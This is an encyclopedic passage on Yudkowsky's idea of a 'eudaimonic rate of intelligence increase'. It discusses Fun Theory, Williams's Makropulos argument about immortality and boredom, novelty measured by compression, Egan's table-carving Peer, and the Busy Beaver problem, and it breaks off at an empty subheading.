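# Eudaimonic rates of intelligence increase: how fast a human mind could grow towards superintelligence and still live well as the same person

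## What a eudaimonic rate of intelligence increase means

A eudaimonic rate of intelligence increase is the speed at which a mind should become smarter if its life is to go well. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It concerns how fast people should raise their own intelligence in a future where they can do so without any obvious limit. People might run out of things worth doing if they stayed at one level for ten thousand years. But if an ordinary human mind became vastly larger in an afternoon, it might have different loyalties afterwards, or no longer be the same person.

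Aristotle and other Greek philosophers used the word eudaimonia for living well as a whole. Someone can feel pleasure all day and still lack it. *Fun Theory*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, counts aesthetic stimulation, love, social interaction, learning and challenge among its ingredients alongside pleasure, and describes maximising only one of them as a common mistake. The entry's example is wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's pleasure circuits directly and pursuing nothing else. By this standard, a rate of intelligence increase that left people delighted but no longer curious would not be eudaimonic.

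The standard comes from the values people have now. The LessWrong contributors defend this by arguing that humans have no other basis for a value system, though they allow that people might want to remove a trait such as bloodlust. Relying on current values is a problem for a mind that changes a great deal, because it may end up judging the result by different values from the ones it started with. Such a change in values is called value drift if the mind would not have endorsed it beforehand.

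Intelligence amplification means raising human intelligence by biological or technical means. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Such a mind could come to exist through growth, in which an existing person becomes more and more intelligent until she is superintelligent, or through creation, in which somebody makes a new mind that is highly intelligent from the start. Training a superintelligent AI would be creation, even if the AI went on improving afterwards.

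### Where the phrase came from

Yudkowsky published the first version of the idea on his website on 25 January 2002, as *Singularity Fun Theory*. "Singularity" here means the hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human intelligence remakes the world. He was writing for transhumanists, people who favour using technology to go beyond human limits, and he wanted to settle their common worry that a very intelligent being with unlimited time would either grow bored or have to drug itself into contentment. He looked for one kind of activity that could never run out, and proposed solving complex problems that are new to the solver and break down into smaller problems, with emotional rewards at every level. He pointed out that human appetite already works that way, since people enjoy the smell, taste and chewing of food instead of getting a single burst of pleasure in proportion to the calories.

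In the essay, Yudkowsky offered no full mathematical treatment and claimed only to have found a sufficient kind of fun among possibly many. He called the whole discussion "rather shaky" because it assumed that part of the human cognitive architecture would survive indefinitely. Apes, humans and transhumans each have problems that suit them, and he compared how much fun there is at each level. He did not address how quickly a mind should move from one level to the next until six years later.

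On 15 September 2008 Yudkowsky published *My Childhood Death Spiral*, an essay about his adolescence. He had valued intelligence so highly that he thought it obvious that a superintelligence would also be supremely moral, a belief he describes as his real wrong turn. In a postscript on how his views had changed, he writes that everyone has to have some level of intelligence, and that what matters from the standpoint of fun is that "it should ought to increase over time, not decrease like now". People start life with very unequal intelligence, which he calls the unfairest of all the cards they hold, but everyone's could in principle increase. Yudkowsky half-mocks this thought as a clever way of feeling better.

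Growing too fast can do harm because greater intelligence doesn't guarantee good values. If the abandoned belief that it does were true, there would be much less reason to worry about speed, since each jump would leave a person wiser about what to want.

The Fun Theory series followed three months later, opening on 17 December 2008 with "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun" and running until late January 2009. It was about what would make a very long, technologically unconstrained life worth living. Yudkowsky was responding to critics, including George Orwell, who had noticed that writers cannot seem to imagine a utopia in which anyone would want to live, and to others who had argued against extending human life at all because it would lead to endless boredom. He thought that if nobody could picture a future worth having, people might lose the motivation to work towards one. The phrase "eudaimonic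 rate of intelligence increase" appears in passing in two of the posts.

### A floor and a ceiling

One of them is *Complex Novelty*, dated 20 December 2008. Complex novelty is experience that is new to a mind and that it can still learn from. Yudkowsky spends most of the post arguing that a mind which keeps getting smarter need not run out of it. He also remarks that in a better-designed existence the eudaimonic rate would be "bounded below by the need to integrate the loot of your adventures". "Bounded below" means that the rate has a minimum, so growth can be too slow.

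His argument is brief, but its steps can be reconstructed. People gain knowledge, skills and memories as they live, and a mind has to connect these or they pile up as what he calls a sea of disconnected memories and associations. Connecting more of them takes concepts that cover more of a life at once, and past some point handling such concepts takes a more powerful mind. So intelligence has to rise at least fast enough to keep connecting what a person accumulates. For example, a woman might practise medicine, compose music and govern a city, for a century each. If her mind stayed as it began, she might have three careers' worth of memories with little connection between them. A more powerful mind might let her see what diagnosing a patient and running a city have in common, and use it.

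This floor depends on the woman wanting to keep her past, not on her being bored, although the rest of the post is about boredom. She could find every day of her fourth century absorbing and still be losing her continuity as one person. But people deal with too much experience mostly by forgetting it, and if she were content to let her medical century fade, she would have far less need to grow. She could also write things down or do less. Yudkowsky does not consider these alternatives in the passage, which he introduces with "one suspects". They weaken the claim that growth is necessary, leaving a conditional one: a mind that wants to keep its memories of a very long life, and make sense of them, will probably have to get smarter.

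The upper limit appeared five weeks later, on 26 January 2009, in *31 Laws of Fun*, where Yudkowsky condensed the series into advice for novelists and futurists. Under its fifth law, which includes both limits, people should get smarter quickly enough to integrate their old experiences, but slowly enough to integrate their new intelligence. Integrating old experiences means making sense of what has already happened. Integrating new intelligence presumably means learning to use an enlarged mind and adapting one's habits, plans and attachments to it, though the law does not spell this out.

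The list also gives no argument for it. It deliberately leaves out the background theory and refers the reader to *Complex Novelty*, where the corresponding passage has only the floor. Another of the *31 Laws of Fun*, on altering brains and personalities, recommends small cognitive changes over big ones because big ones go beyond what the person planning them can imagine. That gives some support for caution, but it concerns the size of a change more than its speed.

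With r standing for the rate at which a mind's intelligence rises, the fifth law amounts to

$$r_{\text{floor}} \le r \le r_{\text{ceiling}}$$

where the floor depends on how quickly life supplies experience worth keeping and the ceiling on how quickly the mind can absorb changes to itself. Yudkowsky wrote down no such formula, in either post, and gave no method for finding the two limits. Even this bare version has a consequence he does not discuss, which is that nothing guarantees any room between them. Someone whose life was crowded with new experience, and who needed fifty years to get used to each upgrade, might have a floor above her ceiling. No rate would then suit her. She would have to live more quietly, or find a gentler way of upgrading.

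Defining r requires a measure of intelligence and a unit of time. IQ cannot be the measure, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people, and if everyone became smarter together the average would stay at 100. Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* discusses larger brains, improved mind designs and concepts that generalise more of a life at once, but none of these supplies a scale. A mind running on fast hardware might live through a century of thought in one calendar year, and since integration happens in experience, the rate that matters to that mind is presumably growth per year lived. The *Fun Theory* sequence, described on its AI Alignment Forum page as "a concrete theory of transhuman values", gives little detail on how to measure r.

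### The rate as an alternative to making superior minds

The other post, *Amputation of Destiny* (29 December 2008), discusses the Culture, a fictional society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the Culture on behalf of its human citizens. The phrase occurs three times, always as "some eudaimonic rate of intelligence increase", which leaves the rate unspecified. Yudkowsky uses it to describe a future in which existing people grow up first, at whatever speed suits them, and later decide what further minds to create. He contrasts this with a superintelligence that starts creating powerful new Minds right away.

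Yudkowsky uses the rate here to answer an accusation he imagines transhumanist readers making, that he wants to stop intelligence from ever exceeding the human level. He replies that he expects people to become Minds themselves, given time. This reply doesn't depend on how people integrate memories, but it also doesn't specify how much time they would need. Asking that creation wait for growth is a small request if the eudaimonic rate would take people to the level of a Mind in ten years, but an enormous one if it would take a hundred thousand.

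It is also unclear whose rate is meant. In the comments under *Amputation of Destiny*, one reader objected that the right speed would differ from person to person. Among six billion people, somebody's would be "really really fast", and that person would be as far above everyone else as a newly made Mind would be. So a rate that is good for one person may be bad for other people.

In the September discussion of the childhood essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he would pay to avoid having his intelligence lowered, but would also pay to have been, from early childhood, someone whose priorities were less centred on intelligence. Yudkowsky asked how much Aaronson would pay to keep his present mind but live in a world where it was average. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of what people dislike about being smart is really being smarter than those around them. If he is right,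 whether a rate of growth is good depends partly on whether other people are growing too, which a single number for a single mind cannot capture.

### Three questions and eight cases

The phrase therefore covers three questions: how slow is too slow, how fast is too fast, and whether it is better for existing minds to grow than to create superior ones. Answering one does not settle the others. Someone might think people should grow by tiny steps over thousands of years but still want superintelligent machines built at once, because they could cure diseases that are killing people now. Someone else might object to ever creating superior minds but have no opinion about how quickly a person should upgrade.

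Two cases from fiction mainly concern slow growth. In a play by Karel Čapek, an elixir has kept the heroine, Elina Makropulos, the same age for three hundred years. The philosopher Bernard Williams used her to ask whether an unchanging person would tire of a very long life. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, Peer, a man living as software, has altered himself to love carving table legs and has made more than 160,000 of them. His case raises the question of whether a mind of fixed intelligence runs out of things it can learn.

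The next case uses arithmetic to examine how long a mind could keep improving by two per cent a year. It is followed by the case of a brain upgraded one part at a time, which introduces how enhancement might go wrong and whether going slowly would help. Philosophers also use a thought experiment about a person replaced step by step to consider whether someone can survive a complete transformation if each stage is small.

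The Culture and its Minds directly illustrate the choice between growing into superintelligence and creating it. The same choice arises in practice with the proposal to enhance humans before anyone builds a superintelligent AI, which depends largely on which methods exist and how fast they work. The last case is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had matured further. The AI would predict where human growth leads before humans had done the growing.

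## Elina Makropulos: would an unchanging person tire of a very long life?

In Karel Čapek's play, Elina Makropulos's father, a physician at the court of a sixteenth-century emperor, tests an elixir of life on her. A dose stops her ageing for three hundred years. She lives under a series of names, all with the initials EM, and by the time of the play she has become so bored, cold and indifferent that singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses a second dose and dies. A young woman then destroys the formula, over the protests of some older men.

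The British philosopher Bernard Williams used the story in his essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) to argue that an endless human life would be meaningless. He put Elina's age at 342 and supposed that she had been 42 for three centuries. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) accepts Connie Rosati's correction of her age to 337, which doesn't affect the argument. Elina's character stayed the same along with her body, and Williams thought that everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of that character had already happened to her.

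Elina's mind grows at a rate of zero. Yudkowsky bases his minimum rate on memory rather than boredom. If Williams is right about Elina, boredom gives people a separate reason not to stay as they are.

### Two conditions and a dilemma

Williams distinguished conditional from categorical desires. People have conditional desires on the assumption that they will go on living. Someone who expects to be alive next week will want food, shelter and perhaps painkillers, even if they wish to die. A categorical desire doesn't depend on that assumption and gives a person a reason to stay alive. A woman who longs to finish her novel, for example, wants to live so that she can finish it. Williams thought Elina had run out of categorical desires.

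He also set two conditions that an endless life must meet before anyone has reason to want it. The person who lives it must be the same person who chooses it, not just someone similar, and the later life must suit the aims she has when she chooses.

If Elina's character stays fixed, she will eventually have had every experience that could mean anything to her, and she will be bored. If it changes, she may escape boredom, but her aims in nine hundred years may have so little to do with her present ones that she has no reason now to want that life.

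Fischer (2016), in *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*, the Polish version of his 1994 paper "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad", places both halves of the dilemma under the second condition, although people often summarise the second half as "a changed person wouldn't be me". On his reading, the later woman may be the same person and still lead a life that doesn't attract the present one. This makes the dilemma harder to escape, because even a theory of personal identity that guaranteed Elina's survival would not give her a reason to look forward to it. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin later read Williams as also believing that a person survives only as long as a stable set of categorical desires does, a claim they doubt.

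Anyone who becomes much more intelligent will probably change in character too. So growth can prevent Elina's boredom only if there is an answer to the second half of the dilemma.

### Pleasures worth repeating

Fischer denies that a person with a fixed character must eventually get bored. He grants that some pleasures exhaust themselves. A woman afraid of heights might climb Mount Whitney to prove that she can, feel deep satisfaction, and never want to climb a mountain again. But people want other pleasures again, however much they enjoyed them last time. His example is André, a gourmet who had sought out good goose liver since his childhood in Hungary. When André found a superb one in a small Swiss town, he stayed three extra days and ordered it every evening. Fischer feels much the same about Bach's second partita for solo violin.

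He admits that anyone would soon tire of lobster three times a day, so an immortal would have to space out her pleasures and mix them with friendship, work and much else. He thinks Williams went wrong by imagining eternity filled with one absorbing activity. Williams also demanded something that would make boredom unthinkable, but nobody rejects an ordinary life because it has dull stretches.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin add an example from the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved water after drinking it for sixty-two years, or over 22,000 days. If pleasures wore out after a certain number of repetitions, one enjoyed once a year could last 22,000 years. But thirst renews the pleasure of water every day, and nothing renews a taste for Bach as dependably. Water is also a poor example of something to live for, because the desire for it is conditional on being alive. Lamont's case shows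 that repetition need not cause boredom, but it doesn't show that a repeated pleasure can give someone a reason to go on living.

Fischer believes that pleasures such as music and good food can keep their appeal in an endless life, since he sees no reason why they should fade merely because life has no end. But his examples all come from lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether a person would still enjoy Bach after a thousand years.

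Even if he is right, such a life might not be very good. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin imagine somebody who has good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month, forever. They accept that this life lacks much of what people care about, including love, friendship and great achievements. They claim only that the person would have some reason to prefer living to dying. That would be enough to refute Williams, who thought no such reason would be left, but the life they describe falls well short of eudaimonia.

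### Projects, forgetting and kinds of boredom

A person can also want things other than her own experiences. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin mention curing diseases, though new ones keep appearing, and reading every interesting novel, though more would be written while she read. They suspect that people who expect boredom picture life's projects as a library with a fixed number of books. They concede that the number of fundamental truths may be fixed, since physicists might one day complete a theory of everything. But people could go on applying that theory to medical, economic and environmental problems.

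1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) lists knowledge, love and friendship, and personal improvement among the desires that philosophers have proposed as inexhaustible. The last of these is the closest to growth. A woman who wanted above all to become wiser could become a little wiser every year and still want to be wiser. Whether she could always find more to learn depends on how much novelty is within her reach.

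Williams objected to a life of endless inquiry on the grounds that someone wholly absorbed in it loses herself. The inquiry might as well go on in anybody's mind, he thought, and she would have no special interest in its being hers. Fischer replies that absorption changes what a person is thinking about, but the thoughts are still hers, as when a mathematician forgets herself while working on a proof.

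1000-Word Philosophy points out that an immortal might also forget having satisfied a desire and then satisfy it again. A woman who lets her memories of a century in medicine fade can take it up again as if it were new, but fewer things will surprise her if she insists on remembering everything.

Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, distinguish situational from habitual boredom and conclude that Williams has no persuasive argument that an immortal must be bored. Situational boredom is a reaction to something in particular, such as a long meeting, while habitual boredom is a settled tendency to find life dull. Repetition clearly causes situational boredom, but Elina's boredom is habitual, and it takes a further argument to show that repeating particular things often enough would make a person tired of everything.

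Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin consider an immortal who still cares about her projects but can't find the energy for them, because there is always more time. They answer that someone immune to ageing and disease could still be killed. Steven Austad, a longevity researcher, calculated in 2010 that such a person would live 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. That is about seventeen times Elina's age, but it is finite, so the immortal would still have some reason to hurry.

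Some philosophers defend weaker versions of Williams's claim. Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, focuses on the danger that a person may outlive her interest in the world and herself, which doesn't require that everyone must. Gorman argues that people with special psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but that no one has good reason to bet on being such a person. The bet is less bad for someone who can end her life, as Elina could, because she risks some bad years at the end rather than an eternity of them. Someone who can alter her own mind could also change herself instead.

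### Changing by steps a person endorses

Fischer thinks people could value a future in which their characters change, provided each change results from reflecting on their experiences in light of the character they have at the time. Someone who thrives on the excitement of Manhattan can foresee preferring warmth and quiet in old age, and doesn't regard that future as worse than death. They would rightly feel differently about a change caused by brainwashing, coercion or deception.

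Fischer's test can miss a drift in values, because a person may approve of each change even if she would have rejected their combined result at the start. Suppose a composer becomes fascinated by the mathematics of harmony, then by mathematics in general, and by her fifth century cares neither for music nor for the friends she used to write it for. She considered each change carefully and welcomed it, so she passes the test, but the young composer might still have been horrified by the result.

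Fischer discusses a committed conservative Republican who finds becoming a liberal Democrat unthinkable, and doubts that the man would rather die. He may be right, but preferring a future to death is a low standard, since the young composer could prefer hers to death and still think it a sad waste.

A stricter test would require her to approve of the final result in advance. This would rule out too much, since six-year-olds cannot endorse most of what they will care about at forty, and few people regret growing up. The better test probably lies between the two. She might name a few commitments she wants to keep and leave the rest to her later judgment.

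*31 Laws of Fun* states without argument that the rate has an upper limit. Fischer's test also supplies a reason for one, because reflection takes time. If a woman's intelligence doubled overnight and she woke with new aims, she could not have reached them by reflecting on her experiences at the stages in between, because she never lived through those stages. She could have reflected beforehand on whether to make the jump, as patients do before surgery, but she would have been judging a mind she did not yet understand. Whether she would be the same person is a question for theories of identity.

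### What should bore a mind

Most replies to Williams treat boredom as a danger to avoid, but Yudkowsky's Fun Theory post *In Praise of Boredom* ranks it with sympathy and consciousness as one of the three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. Similarly, Post45's *Bored As Hell* quotes the philosopher Martin Hägglund as arguing that people who could never be bored would have no reason to transform how they live.

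Yudkowsky thinks some repetitive things shouldn't be boring. The lowest level of activity includes breathing and cell division, which allow so few variations that nobody could avoid repeating them, and which make other activities possible. The highest level includes thinking, learning from evidence and valuing sentient minds, which stay the same for a whole life but leave an immense range of particular things to do. He thinks boredom should never operate at this highest level, and gives the example of a physicist who tires of changing her beliefs to fit her observations and decides to believe whatever she reads on an anonymous message board instead.

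Minds should seek novelty at the middle level. He defines novelty as "something with a learnable element not yet covered by previous insights". Replaying one level of a video game forever should bore a person, even if the colour of the pixels changes slightly each time.

Yudkowsky's other example is a conscious chess program that enjoys every game because every game looks different. When it becomes able to watch its own code, it sees the same evaluation and sorting routines running over and over, and all its games seem identical. Yudkowsky admits to a small fear that understanding intelligence might do this to him. He doesn't expect it to, because understanding roughly how a process works is different from watching every step, and a mind able to edit itself could exempt its basic processes from boredom.

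These levels suggest an answer to Williams that Yudkowsky does not spell out. Elina could have kept her deepest commitments while her occupations, tastes and friendships changed. The commitments would give her a reason to care about her later life, and the changes would keep her from boredom. In Williams's dilemma, a character either stays fixed or changes, which leaves out this mixed case. Williams might reply that any fixed set of commitments limits what can matter to a person, and that she would eventually reach the limit. Whether she would depends on how broad the commitments are, since a commitment to understanding the world leaves far more room than a commitment to singing a particular repertoire well.

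### Measuring novelty by compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a way of making "learnable but not yet learned" precise. He starts from the idea that a mind which finds a pattern in its experience can describe that experience more briefly. Herrmann and Schmidhuber, in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, explain the measure in words. Add the number of bits needed to describe the mind's model of the world to the number needed to describe its data with the model's help. Compression progress is the fall in this total once the model has absorbed something new. In symbols,

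$$P = \big[L(M_{\text{old}}) + L(D \mid M_{\text{old}})\big] - \big[L(M_{\text{new}}) + L(D \mid M_{\text{new}})\big]$$

where D is all the data, including the new item, M is the model before or after learning, and L is a length in bits. Counting the model's own length matters, because otherwise a mind could appear to make progress by memorising everything.

Suppose a mind sees a thousand digits, each 0 or 1, and a rule such as "alternate 0 and 1 a thousand times" takes 40 bits to write down. The figure of 40 is invented, but any short rule would give the same result.

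| What the mind sees | Bits before study (model + data) | Bits after study (model + data) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating digits, rule already known | 40 + 0 | 40 + 0 | 0 |
| Results of fair coin tosses | 0 + 1,000 | 0 + 1,000 | 0 |
| Alternating digits, rule not yet noticed | 0 + 1,000 | 40 + 0 | 960 |

The known sequence scores zero because the mind can't shorten its description any further. Coin tosses score zero because they almost never contain a pattern that would shorten them. Fewer than one in 500 such sequences can be compressed by even ten bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than sequences. The mind makes progress only on the sequence with the unnoticed rule, and only once, when it learns the rule.

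Simpler measures of novelty fail on the coin tosses. A machine rewarded whenever it predicts badly can get stuck in front of a television showing static, which it will never learn to predict. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Rewarding compression progress avoids it.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also describe new items that make a mind's earlier experience easier to compress. By this measure, the best new experiences also help a person make sense of her past. This resembles Yudkowsky's idea of integrating old memories, as when the doctor who goes on to govern a city sees what her two careers share.

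A practical weakness of the measure is that it covers only past progress. A bored person has to decide what to try next, but can learn how much progress something offers only by making the effort. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress. Their analysis suggests that it can, and that the prediction depends heavily on how recent the last progress was, but the answer varies sharply with assumptions about what kinds of things there are to find. A century without a new insight might be some evidence, though not proof, that Elina had little left to learn.

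The measure also does not show that learning is good, because a bit saved by noticing a dull regularity in bus timetables counts as much as a bit saved by understanding a friend.

### Do people actually seek learnable novelty?

In two experiments published in 2012, Celeste Kidd and colleagues showed sequences of visual events to seven- and eight-month-old infants. They used a model of an ideal learner to calculate how surprising each event was, given what had come before. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising, a pattern the researchers called the Goldilocks effect. This preference for moderate surprise fits Yudkowsky's middle level, though an infant need not learn anything from a moderately surprising event.

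Alexandr Ten and colleagues tested learning progress more directly in 2021 by letting adults choose freely among several tasks of different difficulty, one of which was impossible to learn. People used their success rate to avoid tasks that were too easy, and the models that best predicted their choices also included their recent improvement.

Both experiments lasted minutes or hours, so they provide little evidence of what anyone would want after three centuries. In 2022, Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate looked at whole lives. They proposed the "psychologically rich life" as a third kind of good life, alongside the happy life and the meaningful one. A psychologically rich life is full of varied and interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. When people in several countries had to choose one of the three, most chose a happy or meaningful life and a minority chose a psychologically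 rich one.

Commenters on *In Praise of Boredom* disagree along similar lines. One objected that Yudkowsky was describing his own boredom, not humanity's, since plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year and want new things mainly as signs of status. Another contrasted people who can play the same racing game thousands of times with people who always need the newest adventure. If people do differ in this way, a minimum growth rate based on boredom would be high for some and close to zero for others.

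### Why preference doesn't settle value, and the hedonist's objection

Even if everyone preferred learnable novelty, they might be wrong to value it for its own sake. People also crave more sugar than is good for them, and both cravings evolved because they once helped people survive and reproduce. Yudkowsky thinks boredom did evolve to make people explore, but he replies that people now explore for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control. This shows that a preference can outlast its original purpose, but leaves open whether this one is worth keeping.

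He does not think every intelligent agent must want novelty. A machine that cared only about making paperclips would search for better methods for as long as searching helped, then use the best one over and over without getting bored. Aliens without human boredom might spend their whole history playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game. Readers who find that future disappointing, as most will, are applying the human values whose authority is in question.

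A hedonist believes that only how experiences feel makes a life go well. One commenter saw no reason not to "collapse … into orgasmium", an imagined state of pure pleasure, once people had met obligations such as preventing suffering elsewhere. For a hedonist, boredom is bad because it is unpleasant, and novelty is good when it pleases. If somebody could switch off Elina's boredom and leave her delighted by every song, a hedonist would see nothing wrong with her life and no need for her to become more intelligent.

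We can test hedonism by comparing two lives that feel equally pleasant throughout. In one, a woman relives the same delightful day for a thousand years and forgets it each night. In the other, she learns, makes things and remembers them. People who think the second life is better must value something besides pleasure. The hedonist can answer that they are relying on a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where a person who stopped learning would usually suffer for it later. That would explain their judgment, but it gives no independent reason to abandon it. The standard of eudaimonia counts learning as part of living well, so by that standard Elina's life lacked something even before she noticed that she was bored. Showing that she also needed a more powerful mind would require evidence that she was running out of things to learn with the one she had.

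## Peer's table legs: does a mind of fixed intelligence run out of things to learn?

In Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), a man called Peer lives as software and has carved 162,329 table legs. He can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Earlier, he studied the human brain for sixty-seven years, until he understood consciousness to his own satisfaction. He then wrote more than three hundred comic operas, read all the higher mathematics in the library and contributed several new results to group theory. Each pursuit absorbed him completely while it lasted.

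Peer began as a digital copy of a man named David Hawthorne. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) describes how Peer adjusts his simulated brain and gives himself a series of invented pasts, until only faint memories link the people he has been. His exoself, a program that manages his mind from outside, imposes a new vocation at random intervals.

Yudkowsky found the passage "utterly horrifying" and described the whole Fun Theory series as a possible reply to Egan. He took the table legs to mean that Peer, after some group theory, some operas and the solution to consciousness, had nothing better left to learn. A commenter under *Complex Novelty* objected that the exoself picks vocations at random, so the table legs came after the mathematics by chance, and the passage supports this reading. Peer's story shows what it might look like to run out of things to learn, but we need a separate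 argument about whether a human-level mind would.

### How learning uses up fun

Yudkowsky gives the Rubik's Cube as an example of something that teaches a lot. A person who has never seen one has to discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach. He learned the second lesson as a child, after working on a cube on and off for months. He followed the instructions in a library book and found that his cube had no solution, because someone had taken it apart and put it back together wrongly. A cube reassembled at random is solvable only one time in twelve, because some changes, such as flipping a single edge piece, can't be made by any series of turns.

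The second scrambled Rubik's Cube is less exciting to solve than the first, and a four-dimensional version would probably add little. Yudkowsky writes, "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun." The cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and solving one every second would take more than a trillion years. But a handful of memorised sequences solves them all, so a person who knows those sequences would learn nothing from most of the positions.

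Peer would run out of things to learn about table legs in much the same way. Psychologists have found that people get faster with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts, roughly following a power law. Suppose the time needed for the nth leg is proportional to $n^{-0.3}$, with the exponent chosen only for illustration. The second leg would then take 19 per cent less time than the first, and the 162,329th would take about two millionths less than the one before it. Peer would still be improving, though not enough to notice. One commenter imagined that the 89,402nd piece of wood might have something crawling in it and upset Peer's whole theory of table legs, but such surprises would be rare.

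If learning uses up fun, and more intelligent minds learn faster, then those minds should run out of fun sooner. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a person. Yudkowsky jokes that Peer should make himself so stupid, and so bad at generalising, that every table leg is an exciting new challenge.

Yudkowsky answers that intelligence also brings new problems within reach. A chimpanzee can't understand the Rubik's Cube. He calls the problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless for a mind its Fun Space. As a person learns, some problems become too easy and drop out, while others that were hopeless become merely very hard. For instance, inventing group theory is easier after solving the cube. He thinks a larger or better-designed brain can also make problems solvable that no amount of preparation would otherwise bring within reach. He also thinks human Fun Space exceeds the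 chimpanzee's by more than the difference in brain size.

The comparison with chimpanzees suggests that intelligence both widens the range of interesting problems and speeds up boredom, but it doesn't show which effect is larger. Some of the difference between the species also comes from culture, because humans inherit problems from other people. Someone who grew up alone on an island would have a human brain but no cubes or group theory.

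### A toy model

A simple model separates the two effects. It is not Yudkowsky's, and its numbers are invented. Let I be a mind's intelligence, starting at 1. Suppose its Fun Space contains $cI^a$ lessons and that it uses them up at a rate of $kI^b$ a year, where c and k are constants. At a fixed level of intelligence, the supply lasts

$$T = \frac{cI^a}{kI^b} = \frac{c}{k}\,I^{a-b}$$

years. Greater intelligence lengthens the supply only if a is larger than b. Let c be 1,000 and k be 1, so that a mind at the starting level has enough to learn for a thousand years.

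| | a = 2, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply at the starting level | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Supply at twice that level | 2,000 years | 1,000 years | 500 years |
| Supply at ten times that level | 10,000 years | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| Slowest growth after year 1,000 that avoids running out | one starting intelligence added every 2,000 years | 0.1 per cent a year | none is enough after year 2,000 |

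The last row describes a woman who stays at her starting level of intelligence for a thousand years, learns everything available there, and then grows just fast enough to keep finding something new. Lessons she has already learned do not become new again. If Fun Space grows faster with intelligence than her consumption does, very slow growth is enough, and she doubles her original intelligence only in year 3000 of her life. If her consumption grows faster, each improvement raises it by more than it raises the supply, and her intelligence would have to become infinite by year 2000. In that case the joke about becoming stupid is good advice, since halving her intelligence at the start would have made the supply last twice as long.

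Nobody has measured a or b. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky guessed from the step between apes and humans that Fun Space grows exponentially with intelligence, but admitted that he lacked the mathematics to show it. Six years later he argued that much slower growth would be enough. A brain that stores N bits can represent about $2^N$ problems, and he thought that even if only $N^2$ of them were fun, there would be far more than anyone could handle. If N is $10^{14}$, a plausible order of magnitude for a human brain, $N^2$ is $10^{28}$. At one problem a second, that would last about three hundred billion billion years. But counting problems can overstate how much there is to learn. The Rubik's Cube has 43 quintillion positions but only a few lessons, and the $10^{28}$ problems might also contain far fewer lessons than their number suggests.

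In one strict sense, a mind of fixed size must run out of things to learn. With N bits it has only $2^N$ possible states, so if it lives forever it will eventually repeat one exactly. One commenter, an admirer of Peer, reports that Peer thinks an experience has no value if anyone has already had exactly the same one. On that view, an immortal who never grows will eventually have nothing left worth doing. But for a brain of $10^{14}$ bits, the number of states has about thirty trillion digits, and the mind could run out of things to learn long before it had been through them all.

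Yudkowsky thinks people will have to leave each level of their Fun Space after exploring an infinitesimal fraction of it. He compares their regret to that of a player who likes to kill every monster in a computer game before moving on. So on his account, a mind has some reason to grow other than exhausting its Fun Space.

### The Busy Beaver argument for endless insights

Fun Space could also fail if there are only so many deep ideas like the ones hidden in the cube. A mind that had learned them all would be left with facts such as 845 × 109 = 92,105, which is true and possibly new to the reader but not exciting. *Complex Novelty* answers this worry with the Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

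A Turing machine is a very simple idealised computer that reads a 0 or a 1 on an endless tape. Depending on that symbol and on which of its n internal states it is in, it writes a symbol, moves one square and enters a new state, or halts. When started on a tape of zeros, some n-state machines halt and others run forever. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

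No computer program can calculate BB(n) for every n. If one could, we could use it to tell whether any given machine halts, by running the machine for BB(n) steps. If it were still going after that, it would never stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this for all machines. Yudkowsky concluded that the longest-running machines form something like an infinite series of learnable insights that no general rule could summarise. He called the argument suggestive but inconclusive.

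When he wrote it, mathematicians had proved the first four values, which are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and believed that the fifth was 47,176,870. In 2024 an online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers proved that this was correct. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which covers 181,385,789 machines. A program called a proof assistant checked every step. General methods dealt with all but thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these behaves chaotically for more than $5 \times 10^{51}$ steps before it settles into an endless loop.

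Radó wrote in 1963 that even the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless". In 1990 Allen Brady, who had solved that case by then, predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. People proved it in 2024 with better computers, new methods and hundreds of collaborators, although human brains had hardly changed since 1963. This suggests that a mind of fixed intelligence can solve many problems that look out of reach.

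The six-state value may be different. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys proved that it is larger than a tower of exponents (ten to the power of ten, and so on) whose height is a second such tower, whose height is a third, made of about eight tens. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 1,303 undecided machines at the end of October 2026. One of them, Antihydra, comes down to a simple question. If you start with 8 and keep multiplying by one and a half, rounding down each time, will the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one? The answer is almost certainly no, since about half of the numbers should be odd, but nobody knows how to prove it.

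#### Are these facts learnable?

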